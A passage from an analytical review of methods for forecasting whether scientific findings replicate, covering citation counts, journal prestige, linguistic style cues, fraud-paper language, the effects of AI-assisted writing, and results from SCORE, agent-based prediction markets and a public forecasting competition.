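In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) compared citations of 80 papers from three replication projects, which covered psychology, economics, and experiments published in *Nature* and *Science*. By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had received on average 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more a year. The difference was similar after the researchers controlled for the number of authors, the length of the paper and other characteristics.

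The gap hardly changed after the replication results came out, and only 12% of the later citations that the researchers checked acknowledged a failed replication.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting. They couldn't test this, but a simple example shows how it would produce the pattern. Suppose a journal receives 100 manuscripts. Half are interesting, half are robust, and the two properties are unrelated, so there are 25 manuscripts of each combination. The journal rejects only the 25 that are neither. Of the 50 interesting papers it publishes, 25 are robust, while all 25 of the dull ones are. Interest, and the citations it attracts, would therefore predict lower robustness among published papers. If a model learned this relationship from published papers, its predictions wouldn't carry over to manuscripts that no journal has selected,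 because interest and robustness are unrelated there.

Other data don't show the same gap. In Dougherty and Horne's 190 replications, the more highly cited papers were, if anything, slightly more likely to replicate, and the analysis favoured no relationship by 13 to 1. The Notre Dame release also reports no significant difference in citations between successful and failed replications. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy themselves mention that a simple correlation across a wider set of replication projects is slightly in the other direction.

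Part of the disagreement probably comes from how the researchers handled very highly cited papers. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy compared average citation counts, which a few famous papers can dominate, and the gap they found was largest for *Nature* and *Science*. Dougherty and Horne used the logarithm of citations, which reduces those papers' influence, and their data came from psychology replication projects.

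Carol Ting also objects to the labels, in a blog post that shares the paper's title, *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024). She says the analysis seems to treat every replication with a p-value above 0.05 as proof that the original finding was a false positive, which the Open Science Collaboration had warned against. Her criticism affects the interpretation more than the correlation. If many of the failed replications missed real effects, scientists were citing findings that had failed to replicate but were not necessarily false.

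Citations are a poor cue because their relationship with replication changes direction from one dataset to another, and a new manuscript hasn't been cited yet.

### Journal prestige, authors and media attention

The evidence slightly favours a negative link between journal prestige and replicability. Dougherty and Horne estimated that a paper with a 50% chance of replicating would have about a 31% chance if its journal's impact factor were 2.7 times as high, but the data favoured this relationship over no relationship by only 1.5 to 1. In a collection of about 45,000 articles, they also found that the statistical evidence behind significant results was slightly weaker in high-impact journals. This difference was convincing but tiny. The estimated probability that a significant result reflected a real effect fell only from about 0.90 to 0.87 across the range of impact factors.

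University prestige has no visible relationship with the text model's replication scores or with actual replication outcomes. The studies share some of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

Results conflict on whether authors' citation records predict replication. According to the Notre Dame release, the first author's total citations were positively related to both success in actual replications and the model's scores. Dougherty and Horne found no such relationship in the 100 studies of the Reproducibility Project: Psychology, and report odds of 131,062 to 1 in favour of no effect. The choice of units probably contributes a lot to these odds, because the analysis appears to measure the effect of a single extra citation, which would be tiny even if citations mattered. Over a difference of 5,000 citations, their interval allows a study's chance of replicating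 to go from 40% to anywhere between about 20% and 46%, so well-cited authors may still have a modest advantage.

Any such advantage may come from money for larger samples, or from differences between subfields in how much people publish. Experience itself seems less important, since Kellogg Insight reports that the model's scores didn't depend on whether the first author was a newcomer or a senior scholar.

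The number of authors, which ranked high in several models based on coded features, also predicted poorly in the 190 replications. Its estimated relationship with replicability was slightly positive, whereas it had been negative in earlier models, and the analysis favoured no relationship by 34 to 1.

Surprise is the usual explanation for the link between media attention and low replicability scores. Yang Yang, one of the model's creators, says that unexpected results attract more coverage and are less likely to replicate. In the Reproducibility Project: Psychology, findings that raters considered more surprising did replicate less often, although Dougherty and Horne's analysis left open whether the relationship was real. Subfield could also contribute. If journalists like social psychology and the model gives it low scores, media attention and low scores will be correlated even if coverage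 is unrelated to quality within social psychology.

A study of medical news suggests that forecasters can learn more from whether a claim had been tested before than from the journal that published it. *Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers* compared 156 studies that newspapers had covered with later meta-analyses. The meta-analyses confirmed 34% of the studies that were the first on their question and 56% of the later ones. Among the first studies, the journal's impact factor made no difference to whether they were confirmed. Newspapers had covered all of these studies, so the figures can't show whether coverage itself is a bad sign.

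### A sound study in a low-scoring field

Group cues hurt strong studies most in fields with low average replication rates. Suppose that in two fields, strong studies have a 70% chance of replicating and weak ones a 30% chance. In field A, 62.5% of studies are strong, so the overall rate is 55%. In field B, only 17.5% are strong, so the overall rate is 37%. These overall rates are roughly the text model's averages for personality and social psychology, respectively.

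A predictor that used only the field would give a strong study in field B a score of 0.37, although its real chance of replicating is 70%. It would give a weak study in field A a score of 0.55, although its real chance is 30%. The scores would still be perfectly calibrated, because each one matches the replication rate in its field, so checking calibration across the whole set of papers wouldn't reveal these errors.

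In this example, adding the field to a model that measured a study's strength perfectly would change nothing. But real models measure strength badly, so they use the field as a proxy for it. The worse the measurement, the more a study's score depends on other studies in its field. A researcher in field B who doubles her sample may then raise her score very little, because most of it comes from her field.

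Using the author's record raises a similar problem for early-career researchers, who have few publications however careful they are. Dougherty and Horne also note that women and members of underrepresented minorities receive fewer citations, so a score that rewards past citations would disadvantage them. Dougherty and Horne point out that employers try to avoid such measures when selecting staff unless the measures predict performance well, and the evidence that an author's citations predict replication is weak.

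The harm this does depends on how the scores are used. If funders use low scores to decide which published studies to replicate first, a sound study in field B may get an extra replication, and a success would show that the score was wrong. If they use the scores to decide which projects to fund, the study may never take place, so there will be no result to reveal the error.

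## Hedged and promotional wording

Papers in the same journal differ in their wording, which readers often take as a clue to how far the authors trust their results. Linguists use "hedges" for words that weaken a claim, such as "might", and "boosters" for words that strengthen one, such as "proven". According to *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), hedging seems to be standard in academic writing, though its frequency differs between fields and languages.

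Herzenstein and colleagues looked for wording associated with successful replication, using the same 299 studies on which they had compared text with coded features. They concluded that the writing in replicable studies is detailed and confident, while the writing in the others is vaguer and contains more attempts to persuade. There is moderately good evidence that wording helps forecast replication, but much weaker evidence for their explanation.

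### How much style adds to a forecast

Of the 299 studies, which came from 272 papers, 42% had replicated. The coded features included each study's statistics and effect type, the authors' seniority and gender, citations, publication year, the replication project, whether the original authors had advised the replicators, and 43 topic keywords. According to Herzenstein and colleagues, a research assistant assigned keywords to the 121 psychology papers that had none.

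The team measured style with Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that calculates the share of a text's words in each of 92 categories, such as prepositions or positive emotion. They added a readability score and three measures of how closely the text follows the structure of a typical story. The table shows the average AUC over the same 10,000 random splits as before.

| Source of the text | Coded features only | Style measures only | Coded features and style | Coded features, style and word vectors |
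|---|---|---|---|---|
| The replicated study's section | 0.696 | 0.683 | 0.713 | 0.725 |
| The whole paper | 0.696 | 0.671 | 0.702 | 0.716 |
| The abstract | 0.675 | 0.572 | 0.665 | 0.666 |

Using everything from the study's own section raised the AUC by about 0.03, to 0.725. Style alone predicted replicability almost as well as the coded features. The style of abstracts was nearly useless, and adding it made the forecasts slightly worse.

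These figures come from ridge regression, which shrinks all the weights without setting any to exactly zero, and which did best of the three methods the team tried. With elastic net, a mixture of ridge and LASSO, all the text measures together added only 0.008 to the AUC. With XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, they lowered it by 0.005. The choice of method mattered about as much as the text did, although Herzenstein and colleagues say the variations were "not meaningfully different". XGBoost may be a poor choice for so few studies, but the gain of 0.03 is still fragile because it depends on the method.

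### Which words went with success

The team then ran a LASSO regression on most of the style measures at once, with all the coded features held in the model. They also ran a separate regression for each measure, with the same features as controls. The table gives the coefficients from the separate regressions for the main cues. A positive coefficient means that studies with more of the cue's words were more likely to replicate.

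| Feature of the study's text | Common words | Coefficient | p-value | Kept by LASSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers | each, more, all | +0.47 | below 0.01 | yes |
| Prepositions | of, in, to | +0.36 | below 0.05 | yes |
| Auxiliary verbs | were, was, is | +0.31 | 0.05 to 0.10 | yes |
| Certainty | all, positive, completed | +0.30 | below 0.05 | yes |
| Question words | which, when, who | +0.26 | 0.05 to 0.10 | yes |
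| Numbers | two, one, first | +0.24 | above 0.10 | yes |
| Present tense | is, are, be | +0.20 | above 0.10 | yes |
| Adjectives | as, then, after | −0.09 | above 0.10 | yes |
| Affiliation | we, our, interaction | −0.16 | above 0.10 | yes |
| Future tense | then, will, may | −0.26 | 0.05 to 0.10 | yes |
| "They" | they, them | −0.29 | 0.05 to 0.10 | yes |
| "We" | we, our, us | −0.29 | 0.05 to 0.10 | no |
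| Story-like rise and fall of tension | – | −0.32 | 0.053 | not entered |
| Anxiety | aversion, pressure, fear | −0.41 | below 0.05 | yes |
| Abstraction index | – | −0.41 | below 0.05 | not entered |
| Touch and feeling | round, feelings, hand | −0.42 | below 0.05 | yes |
| Positive emotion | positive, value, greater | −0.43 | below 0.05 | yes |

A study with an average number of quantifiers might have a 42% chance of replicating. The coefficients imply that one standard deviation more quantifiers would raise that chance to about 54%, and one standard deviation more positive emotion words would lower it to about 32%.

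The evidence for numbers, the present tense, affiliation words and adjectives is the weakest, because only LASSO selected them, and LASSO does not test significance. The story measure did reach significance (p = 0.035) when the team entered all three story measures together.

The other cues could also be due to chance, which is a serious concern. The supplement lists 65 measures of the study's text. Eight were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about three, and none of the eight would pass a standard correction for 65 tests. Semicolons had the largest coefficient (−0.48), but the article's main tables omit them along with other punctuation. It's hard to see why semicolons would indicate a weak experiment, so their ranking first is a reason for caution about the other measures.

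Quantifiers and certainty words have the best support, since both were significant in the study's section, the whole paper and the abstract. Positive emotion words were significant only in the study's section. Their coefficient was slightly positive in abstracts (+0.14, not significant), where one would expect authors to promote their work most.

LIWC's category for tentative words, which captures real hedges, had a coefficient of only −0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.35 to 0.23. The interval allows for a moderate relationship in either direction, but nothing here supports the idea that hedging is a warning sign. The closest thing to evidence for it is the future-tense category, which includes "may" and "might". But that category's most common word is "then", and it also includes "predicted", which a psychologist may use just to state a hypothesis.

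### What the dictionaries count

LIWC counts words regardless of what they mean in a sentence. Herzenstein and colleagues removed some obvious errors, such as the surname Nosek being counted as a biology word because it begins with "nose", but many less obvious errors remain.

The sentence "All participants completed a total of 40 trials, and accuracy was high" contains four certainty words ("all", "completed", "total" and "accuracy") but expresses no particular conviction. It describes a task with many trials per person, which tends to give precise measurements. If such sentences are more common in replicable studies, the certainty category may reflect the design of the experiment.

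The word "positive" counts toward certainty, which is associated with successful replication, but also toward positive emotion and reward, which are associated with failed replication. In a psychology paper, it may come from "positive correlation" or "positive mood". "Value" also counts toward positive emotion, though in a results section it is often part of "p value".

"Interaction" counts as an affiliation word, alongside "we" and "our". A study that reports many statistical interactions will therefore appear to use more sociable language. In this dataset, the finding that others tried to replicate was an interaction in 28% of the studies that failed to replicate and 13% of those that succeeded. The regressions control for this, but a study can report further interactions that the control does not cover.

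The abstraction index is high when a text contains few articles, prepositions and quantifiers, so frequent use of "the" and "a" counts as a sign of concrete writing. But Herzenstein and colleagues list frequent articles as evidence of vagueness, because LASSO associated them with failure, and articles can't easily be a sign of both. The index also repeats information from the table, which already includes prepositions and quantifiers, two of the index's three components.

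The topic keywords should prevent some of these confusions, but the regressions on style don't control separately for the topics that best predict replication. For these regressions, the team reduced the keywords to 19 by merging any keyword with fewer than two successes or two failures into an "other" group, which is a sensible way to get stable estimates. The merged keywords include embodiment (whether bodily sensations, such as warmth, influence thought), relationships, and mathematics or statistics. Going by the percentages in the supplement, only 1 of 11 embodiment studies and 1 of 11 relationships studies replicated, while all 6 studies with a mathematics or statistics keyword did.

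Embodiment studies are full of words like "hand", "weight" and "warmth", which LIWC counts as touch and feeling, and mathematical tasks are full of numbers and quantifiers. So at least part of what looks like style in the table could reflect the subject of the experiment. This explains the gain in AUC less well, because the forecasting models kept 43 keywords. But ridge regression shrinks the coefficient of a keyword that applies to only a few studies, so the wording probably still added some information about topic.

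### Whether style reveals private doubts

Herzenstein and colleagues suggest that authors have a hunch about whether their study would replicate and that, knowingly or not, it affects how they write. Brian Uzzi gave a similar explanation for his text models. Herzenstein's team points out that style improved the forecasts more often when measured in the study's own section (64.5% of splits) than in the whole paper (55.4%). One would expect this difference if authors trusted some of a paper's experiments more than others, but also if the words reflected the design and results, which authors describe in the study's section.

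Authors can also write confidently without a hunch, because they can see their own p-values. Somebody with p = 0.0001 has a good public reason to write more firmly than somebody with p = 0.04. The models control for the p-value, but they use the raw value. On that scale, the step from 0.04 to 0.03 is as large as the step from 0.0101 to 0.0001, although the second is a far bigger change in the evidence. The models also include effect size, sample size and power, which capture some of the difference, but the wording may capture some of the rest.

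The most direct test of the idea uses the six articles that contain both a study that replicated and one that failed. Comparing studies within an article holds the authors, the journal and much of the topic constant. Of 62 text features, 26 differed between the paired studies by at least 0.3 standard deviations, and 20 of those differed in the same direction as in the full dataset. Herzenstein and colleagues regard this as support for their interpretation but say that six pairs are too few for formal tests.

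Twenty out of 26 is less impressive on closer inspection. Many of the features overlap, so they aren't 26 separate pieces of evidence. Some had no real direction to agree with. Causal words, for example, count as an agreement, but their coefficient in the full dataset was −0.002. The most important cues did badly:

| Cue that was significant in the full dataset | Difference between siblings, in standard deviations | Same direction as in the full dataset? |
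|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers | 0.13 | yes |
| Prepositions | 0.14 | yes |
| Certainty | 0.50 | no |
| Positive emotion | 0.33 | yes |
| Touch and feeling | 0.84 | no |
| Abstraction index | 0.14 | yes |
| Anxiety | 0.00 | yes |
| Semicolons | 0.04 | no |

Certainty words are the main evidence that authors write more confidently about replicable studies, but they were more common in the siblings that failed to replicate. Of the eight significant cues, only positive emotion showed a sizable difference in the expected direction.

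The sibling studies also differed in the strength of their evidence. The average p-value was 0.014 for those that replicated and 0.056 for those that failed, and the average correlations were 0.37 and 0.27. Even if the wording had differed consistently, the authors could have been responding to the strength of their results.

Prediction markets had covered 99 of the studies. When the team added the text to the model, the correlation between its forecasts and the final market prices rose from 0.51 to 0.61. The team infers that traders picked up on the same signals in the wording, consciously or not.

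That inference is flawed because the model was trained on the outcomes of all 299 studies, including these 99. Market prices averaged 0.72 for studies that replicated and 0.52 for studies that failed, so any model that fits the outcomes more closely will tend to agree more with the market. Adding more than a hundred text measures lets a model fit its training data more closely whether or not traders pay attention to words. The team could avoid this problem by predicting each of the 99 studies with a model that was not trained on that study's outcome.

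The result for positive words is compatible with Yang, Wu and Uzzi's finding of no link between persuasion words and the forecasts of their 2020 text model. The 2020 check examined a model's scores, while Herzenstein and colleagues studied actual outcomes, and the word lists differed. The earlier check was also too small to reliably detect a coefficient of −0.43, which corresponds to a correlation of only about −0.2.

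Authors' private doubt may explain a small part of the signal, but there is no good evidence that it does. Researchers could test this by asking authors, before any replication, how likely each of their studies is to replicate, and then checking whether the wording matches those answers when the design and results are held constant.

### Language in retracted papers

If weak research has a recognizable style, it should be clearest in papers whose authors knew their results were false. In *Retractions Revisited*, Markowitz (2026) compared 800 papers retracted for fraud with 800 unretracted papers from the same journals and years, nearly always on the same topic. Most were biomedical. Two language models identified fraud from the retraction notices, and a third resolved their disagreements.

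He tested the theory that fraudulent authors obscure their work to make it harder to check. His index of obscure writing combined five features: jargon, abstraction, causal words, few positive words and low readability. Fraudulent papers scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on the index, a small difference. The five features together had an AUC of 0.627. With all 109 LIWC measures the AUC was 0.781, and with counts of individual words and two-word phrases it was 0.830.

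The fraudulent papers were easier to read than the genuine ones, the opposite of what was expected, though this was only one of the five features. Markowitz suggests that the cause may be paper mills, businesses that produce fake papers, sometimes by formula.

The markers of fraud agree only partly with those of failed replications:

| Marker | Papers retracted for fraud | Studies that failed to replicate |
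|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | more | more |
| Words that draw distinctions ("but", "not") | fewer | fewer (LASSO only) |
| Positive words | fewer | more |
| Adjectives | fewer | more (LASSO only) |
| Causal words | more | no difference |
| Obscurity index | higher | no difference |

Deception research can explain both an excess and a shortage of positive words, so it doesn't help much in deciding what they mean. Markowitz expected fewer positive words in fraudulent papers because liars know that their results are too good to be true and misjudge the right tone. Herzenstein and colleagues found more of them in studies that failed to replicate, and explain the excess as an attempt to persuade.

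The two groups of papers differ in kind. Most studies that fail to replicate probably come from honest authors whose samples were too small, and there is no reason why they should write like people who invent data. The two groups also come from different fields. Evidence about liars therefore can't be used to interpret the style of nonreplicable studies. Herzenstein and colleagues use it this way when they call certain markers deceptive, though they add that such studies rarely involve explicit lying.

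Markowitz favors the explanation that people describing an experiment that never took place have fewer details to report. Adjectives, his measure of detail, accounted statistically for 86% of the difference in obscurity. Some of this may be built into the measures, since he gives "more" as an example of both an adjective and a quantifier, and a lack of quantifiers raises the obscurity index. He also did not match the papers by the authors' first language, which can affect the use of articles and prepositions.

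The rarity of fraud is the bigger obstacle to screening. In a sample where half the papers were fraudulent, the model with all the LIWC measures caught 76% of the fraudulent papers and wrongly flagged 32% of the genuine ones. If 1% of papers were fraudulent, only about 2% of the papers it flagged would be fraudulent. Markowitz says that such models are not accurate enough to detect future fraud.

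### How AI-assisted writing changes the markers

These links between style and replication all come from papers written without chatbots. Herzenstein and colleagues collected citation counts for the papers they studied in January 2022, ten months before the release of ChatGPT. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) estimate in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* that by December 2025, 89% of open-access biomedical papers showed signs of AI-assisted writing. For words that became more common after ChatGPT, they projected each word's earlier trend forward and measured how far its actual use exceeded that projection.

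Some of the affected words are in the dictionaries that Herzenstein and colleagues used. "These", an impersonal pronoun, appeared in 50% of biomedical abstracts in December 2025, compared with the 33% implied by the earlier trend. Impersonal pronouns were associated with failure in the LASSO model. *Is ChatGPT Transforming Academics' Writing Style?* (2024) found that "is" and "are", two of the most common words in the present-tense category, became rarer in abstracts on the preprint server arXiv. Both changes would lower a forecast that relied on these categories, even if the research stayed the same.

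*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) reports that words favoured by AI models became about 130% more frequent between 2015 and 2025 in both abstracts and main text, so a forecaster cannot avoid the problem by ignoring abstracts. Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of AI assistance in 68% of short passages from Discussion sections and 32% of those from Methods sections. AI assistance also varies by country, from 28% of papers in the UK to 85% in South Korea in 2025. A predictor that responds to AI-favoured words could therefore respond partly to where the authors work.

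*Large language models reshape the language of science* (2025) isolates the effect of editing with an experiment in which language models polished 1,000 abstracts that Chinese authors had published in 2020. The editing made the vocabulary more sophisticated and the sentence structure more compact. The studies themselves stayed the same, so any resulting change in a replication score would be an error.

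The effect of AI-assisted writing on hedging depends on the model and on what the author asks it to do. Jang, Lee and Choi (2026), in *SciZoom*, compared 44,946 machine-learning papers from before and after ChatGPT's release and found a 23% decline in hedging. They attribute the decline to AI-assisted writing, although a comparison of two periods can't rule out other changes in the field.

More recent models can instead add hedges when they rewrite a paper. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, asked twelve models to rewrite 77 paragraphs from computer science papers so that they would hold up under peer review. They counted the qualifications that nothing in the original paragraph supported. In paragraphs analysing results, the human-written text had 0.04 of these per 100 words, while text rewritten by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 1.30. Astra also weakened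 or narrowed 38% of the original claims and retracted 8%. When the researchers asked only for polishing, the models added almost no such qualifications.

Two PhD students checked added qualifications and retractions against the full papers. Most of the qualifications were redundant, but most of the retractions corrected real overstatements. A cautious sentence in a new paper may therefore reflect a limitation of the study, or only the wording of a prompt. It is just as easy to ask a model for the reverse edit, and *Style over Substance?* (2026) includes a prompt for replacing hedges with boosters while leaving every claim and number unchanged.

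The same cue can predict opposite outcomes depending on whether a text was written with AI assistance. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed preprints posted between 2018 and mid-2024. Preprints with more complex writing were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they showed no signs of AI assistance, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Promotional language showed the same reversal, as did writing complexity when the outcome was expert reviewers' scores for submissions to a machine-learning conference.

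Publication is a poor substitute for replication, since reviewers may reward features that make a result less reliable. Promotional language was associated with publication in the preprints written without AI assistance, but among studies that were retested, positive words were associated with failure to replicate. Kusumegi and colleagues also had to infer AI use from the abstracts, which would miss authors who edit the output heavily. Still, if complex writing no longer indicates effort because a chatbot can produce it, there is little reason to expect the longer sentences and extra prepositions that Herzenstein and colleagues list to mean what they did before.

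*LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026), which covers 69,209 health informatics articles, concludes that AI-assisted writing is not simply a marker of lower-quality scholarship. Authors who write in a second language have good reasons to use AI assistance.

Writing style also changed before chatbots existed. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025) cites an analysis of about 2.4 million abstracts from research funded by the US National Institutes of Health, in which promotional adjectives became significantly more common between 1985 and 2020. A fixed threshold for "too positive" would therefore have flagged more and more papers over those years, regardless of any change in their quality.

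Herzenstein and colleagues recommend recalibrating their model as new replications appear, partly because authors may change how they write once they know the findings. There is hardly any data for doing this with AI-assisted papers. Even SCORE covers only papers published up to 2018.

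## Tests on claims whose replications were not yet known

Most accuracy figures for these models come from replications that were already finished. The researchers hid some outcomes from the model, but anyone could look them up. In SCORE and in a later public competition, teams had to forecast results that nobody had published yet. This is a stricter test, and machine forecasts have generally been less accurate on it.

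### What cross-validation can miss

Information about an outcome can leak into a model's inputs without anyone noticing. The duplicate papers in the 2023 text model's data were one leak, and the citation counts that Wu and colleagues collected years after the replications may have been another. The risk is greater with language models, because their training text probably includes articles about famous psychology experiments that failed to replicate. A model can then output the right answer because its training text contained it, even if the paper offers few clues.

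New claims also come from other journals, years and replication projects, where the overall success rate may differ. If a model learned only from the Reproducibility Project: Psychology, its forecasts would average about 36%. Suppose 55% of the new claims replicate, and the model's forecasts would have a Brier score of 0.22 if they were well calibrated. If every forecast is 0.19 too low, the score rises by 0.19², or about 0.04, to 0.26. That is worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 0.5, even though the model ranks the studies as well as before.

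Researchers can avoid both problems by committing to their forecasts before the results exist, as Altmejd and colleagues did for 21 experiments.

Vu and Faridani estimated their p-value forecast from the original studies alone, so it couldn't overfit the replication outcomes, but those outcomes were already public when they tested it. Its narrow overall lead over prediction markets came from economics, where its Brier score was 0.188 and the markets' was 0.226. In psychology both scored 0.243, barely better than always answering 0.5. On the *Nature* and *Science* studies the markets did better, scoring 0.190 to the forecast's 0.217.

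### SCORE's three machine systems

SCORE funded three automated forecasting systems, which the Center for Open Science lists in its 2026 release. Pennsylvania State University built Synthetic Markets, in which software agents trade on claims. The University of Southern California built MACROSCORE, and the company TwoSix Technologies built A+.

*Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes the three systems' methods, which included the artificial markets, models with interpretable features, reasoning over knowledge graphs (networks of linked facts) and software that parses sentences to reconstruct a paper's argument. The Penn State system used citation data, facts about the authors, the content of the text and statistics such as p-values, according to Rajtmajer's slides, *AI for assessing confidence in published findings* (2023). Together,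 the three systems therefore had access to most of the cues that earlier models had relied on.

The systems' scores matched the distribution of human judgements modestly well, but did not distinguish claims that replicated from claims that didn't.

One reason may be that the teams designed the systems to predict experts' assessments of replicability. Lee distinguishes models that automate human judgement, which are mainly useful for their consistency, from models that learn from outcomes and are meant to be accurate. SCORE's systems were of the first kind. This choice made sense because experts had made forecasts for 3,000 papers, while replication results existed for only a small fraction of them.

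A model that imitates experts loses accuracy both because the experts are sometimes wrong and because it imitates them imperfectly. SCORE's human forecasters achieved an AUC of about 0.76. If a machine's scores have a correlation of 0.4 with forecasts that accurate, and no other connection to the outcomes, its AUC will be only about 0.60. With a correlation of 0.2 it will be 0.55, which is very hard to distinguish from chance with a few dozen replications. The three systems' failure is therefore weaker evidence against the cues themselves than it first appears.

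Brian Nosek, one of SCORE's leaders and the director of the Center for Open Science, told The New York Times (2026) that AI was "picking up some kind of signal" but would need to be much more accurate to be used alone. His colleague Andrew Tyner called the results "still not that impressive".

### Penn State's market with agents and people

The Penn State team also tested a market that learned from replication outcomes directly. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* reports the experiments, held in April 2023. The markets covered 30 SCORE claims, five from each of six fields, and participants couldn't look up the results because SCORE hadn't published them.

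The training data consisted of 402 replication outcomes, 313 from older projects and 89 from SCORE. For each paper, software extracted the same 41 features that Wu and colleagues had used.

Each software agent represents one training paper and trades on a new claim when the new paper's features are close enough to those of its own paper. If its own paper replicated, the agent buys only contracts that pay out when a claim replicates, and if its paper failed, it buys only the opposite contracts. Every purchase moves the price, and the final price is the forecast, which reflects whether the new paper looks more like past successes or past failures. During training, an evolutionary algorithm kept the agents that made money and produced variations of them.

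The agents' final prices ranged only from 0.61 to 0.76, so they forecast success for all 30 claims, as reviewers on PREreview also noticed. Seventeen of the claims replicated, giving the agents an accuracy of 57%.

The design may explain this. The team had to decide how close a new paper must be before an agent trades on it. If the limit is too loose, every agent trades on every paper and the differences between papers disappear. The team chose settings meant to prevent this, but such similar prices suggest that the settings didn't fully work. The training data also included 252 psychology outcomes but only eight from sociology, six from political science and five from education, so an education paper's nearest neighbours would often have been psychology papers.

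The order of the prices could still contain information despite their narrow range. Of the 15 claims the agents priced highest, 10 replicated, compared with 7 of the other 15. The AUC calculated from the published prices is 0.62, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.41 to 0.82.

Researchers traded alongside the agents in a second version of the market and only with each other in a third. The 97 researchers across these two versions could read the full papers. The table compares all three versions using scores calculated from the final prices.

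| Market | Claims | Range of prices | Correct forecasts | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents only | 30 | 0.61–0.76 | 17 (57%) | 0.62 | 0.249 |
| Agents and people | 30 | 0.35–0.90 | 16 (53%) | 0.65 | 0.246 |
| People only | 15 | 0.17–0.94 | 9 (60%) | 0.66 | 0.244 |

A forecaster who knew only that 17 of the 30 claims replicated and gave each a 0.57 probability would also have a Brier score of 0.246. On the 15 claims that all three markets covered, the agents were right 8 times, the mixed market 7 times and the people 9 times, but these differences are too small to mean anything with so few claims.

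The paper reports ten correct forecasts by the people, but one of these is doubtful. For a sociology claim that replicated, the people-only price was 0.23, which is a forecast of failure, yet the results table lists the forecast as "replicated". The label is probably the mistake, because the people's reported average error in sociology (0.536) is correct only if the price was 0.23. But 0.23 may instead be the price of the opposite contract, which would make the real price 0.77. In that case the people did make ten correct forecasts, and their average error in sociology would be 0.428, practically the same as the mixed market's 0.424, so the mixed market would lose its clear advantage over people in that field.

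The team concludes that mixed markets generally match or outperform artificial ones, because their mean absolute error was lower in four of the six fields. But forecasters can lower their mean absolute error by exaggerating. If a claim has a 70% chance of replicating, a forecaster who answers 0.7 has an expected error of 0.42, while one who answers 1 has an expected error of 0.30. The people in the mixed markets pushed prices further from the middle, which can reduce this error even if they know no more than the agents.

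### The Predicting Replicability Challenge

The largest test so far is the Center for Open Science's public competition, which let teams use any automated method, including language models. Teams gave each claim a probability of replicating and could submit up to three sets of forecasts per round. The table compares the rounds.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the replications | SCORE | SCORE | Replicability Project: Health Behavior |
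| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Teams with a Brier score below 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Median AUC | 0.53 | 0.66 | – |
| Median accuracy | 51% | 63% | – |
| Gap in replication rate between top-rated and bottom-rated fifths | 4 points | 45 points | 32 points |

The medians come from the abstract of a Center for Open Science preprint on the first two rounds. According to the abstract, "nearly all" models beat 0.25 in round 2, but according to the organisation's announcement, all teams did. The difference is probably because the announcement includes only each team's best set of forecasts. Choosing the best set after the results are known makes the teams look somewhat better, but it can't explain the improvement, because the same rule applied in round 1.

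#### What the teams had to work with

For each claim, teams received details of the article, the text of the claim and, where available, the effect size and p-value. They could also read the full papers. They didn't face the extraction problem that had kept sample sizes out of Wu and colleagues' model.

Even the short text of a claim can contain several cues. In one example published by the Center for Open Science, the claim is that feeling torn between goals makes people feel pressed for time. It includes the test statistic "F(3,119) = 4.42", from which a reader who knows the notation can tell that the study compared four groups with 123 participants in total. The authors had reported only that p was below 0.05, but the organisers recalculated it as 0.006 and supplied that too.

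#### From round 1 to round 2

Even with all this information, every team in round 1 did worse than a constant forecast of 0.5, though all of them did better than random numbers. The main problem was that the models couldn't rank the claims, which replicated about half the time whether they got high or low probabilities. The forecasts were close on the overall replication rate, since they centred on 0.5 and 52% of the claims replicated.

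In round 2, the fifth of claims with the highest scores replicated 78% of the time, compared with 33% for the fifth with the lowest. These percentages pool forecasts from 15 teams, but all the teams scored the same 130 claims, so a fifth contains only 26 claims for any one team. If the teams mostly agreed, the 95% confidence interval for the 45-point gap runs from about 21 to 69 points.

Eight of the 15 teams had also competed in round 1. None had beaten 0.25 then and all did this time, so stronger newcomers can't be the only reason for the better results. The most likely cause is that the organisers had released the round 1 outcomes for training, which gave the teams 132 more examples from the same programme as the claims they had to forecast. Better methods may also have contributed.

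The forecasts were still not very useful for individual claims. According to the Center for Open Science, the probabilities centred around 0.5 for claims that failed to replicate and closer to 0.6 for those that replicated. The Center wants models to achieve Brier scores consistently below 0.20. With a replication rate of 55%, a perfectly calibrated model would need an AUC of about 0.75 to reach that goal. At the median AUC of 0.66, even perfect calibration would only lower the Brier score to about 0.23.

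#### Why calibration slipped in round 3

In round 3, the fifth of claims rated most likely to replicate did so 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the fifth rated least likely. The models still ranked the claims fairly well, but the claims to which they gave the highest forecasts replicated far less often than predicted, and seven of the 15 teams did worse than if they had forecast 0.5 for every claim.

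The Center for Open Science suggests that the teams expected too many successes because they had learned from two rounds in which slightly more than half of the claims replicated. This explains only part of the problem. If all of a team's forecasts are 0.10 too high, its Brier score worsens by 0.10², or 0.01. A team that would otherwise have scored 0.23 would have scored 0.24 and still beaten the benchmark.

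The claims also came from a different project, on health behaviour, so relationships that held in SCORE may have been weaker there. Chance also matters more with only 41 claims. A well-calibrated model whose long-run Brier score is 0.24 would score above 0.25 on a set that small about a quarter of the time. One fifth of 41 claims is only eight, so the 32-point gap would not be convincing by itself, but it is more believable because the models had shown a similar gap in round 2.

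#### Which cues the winners used

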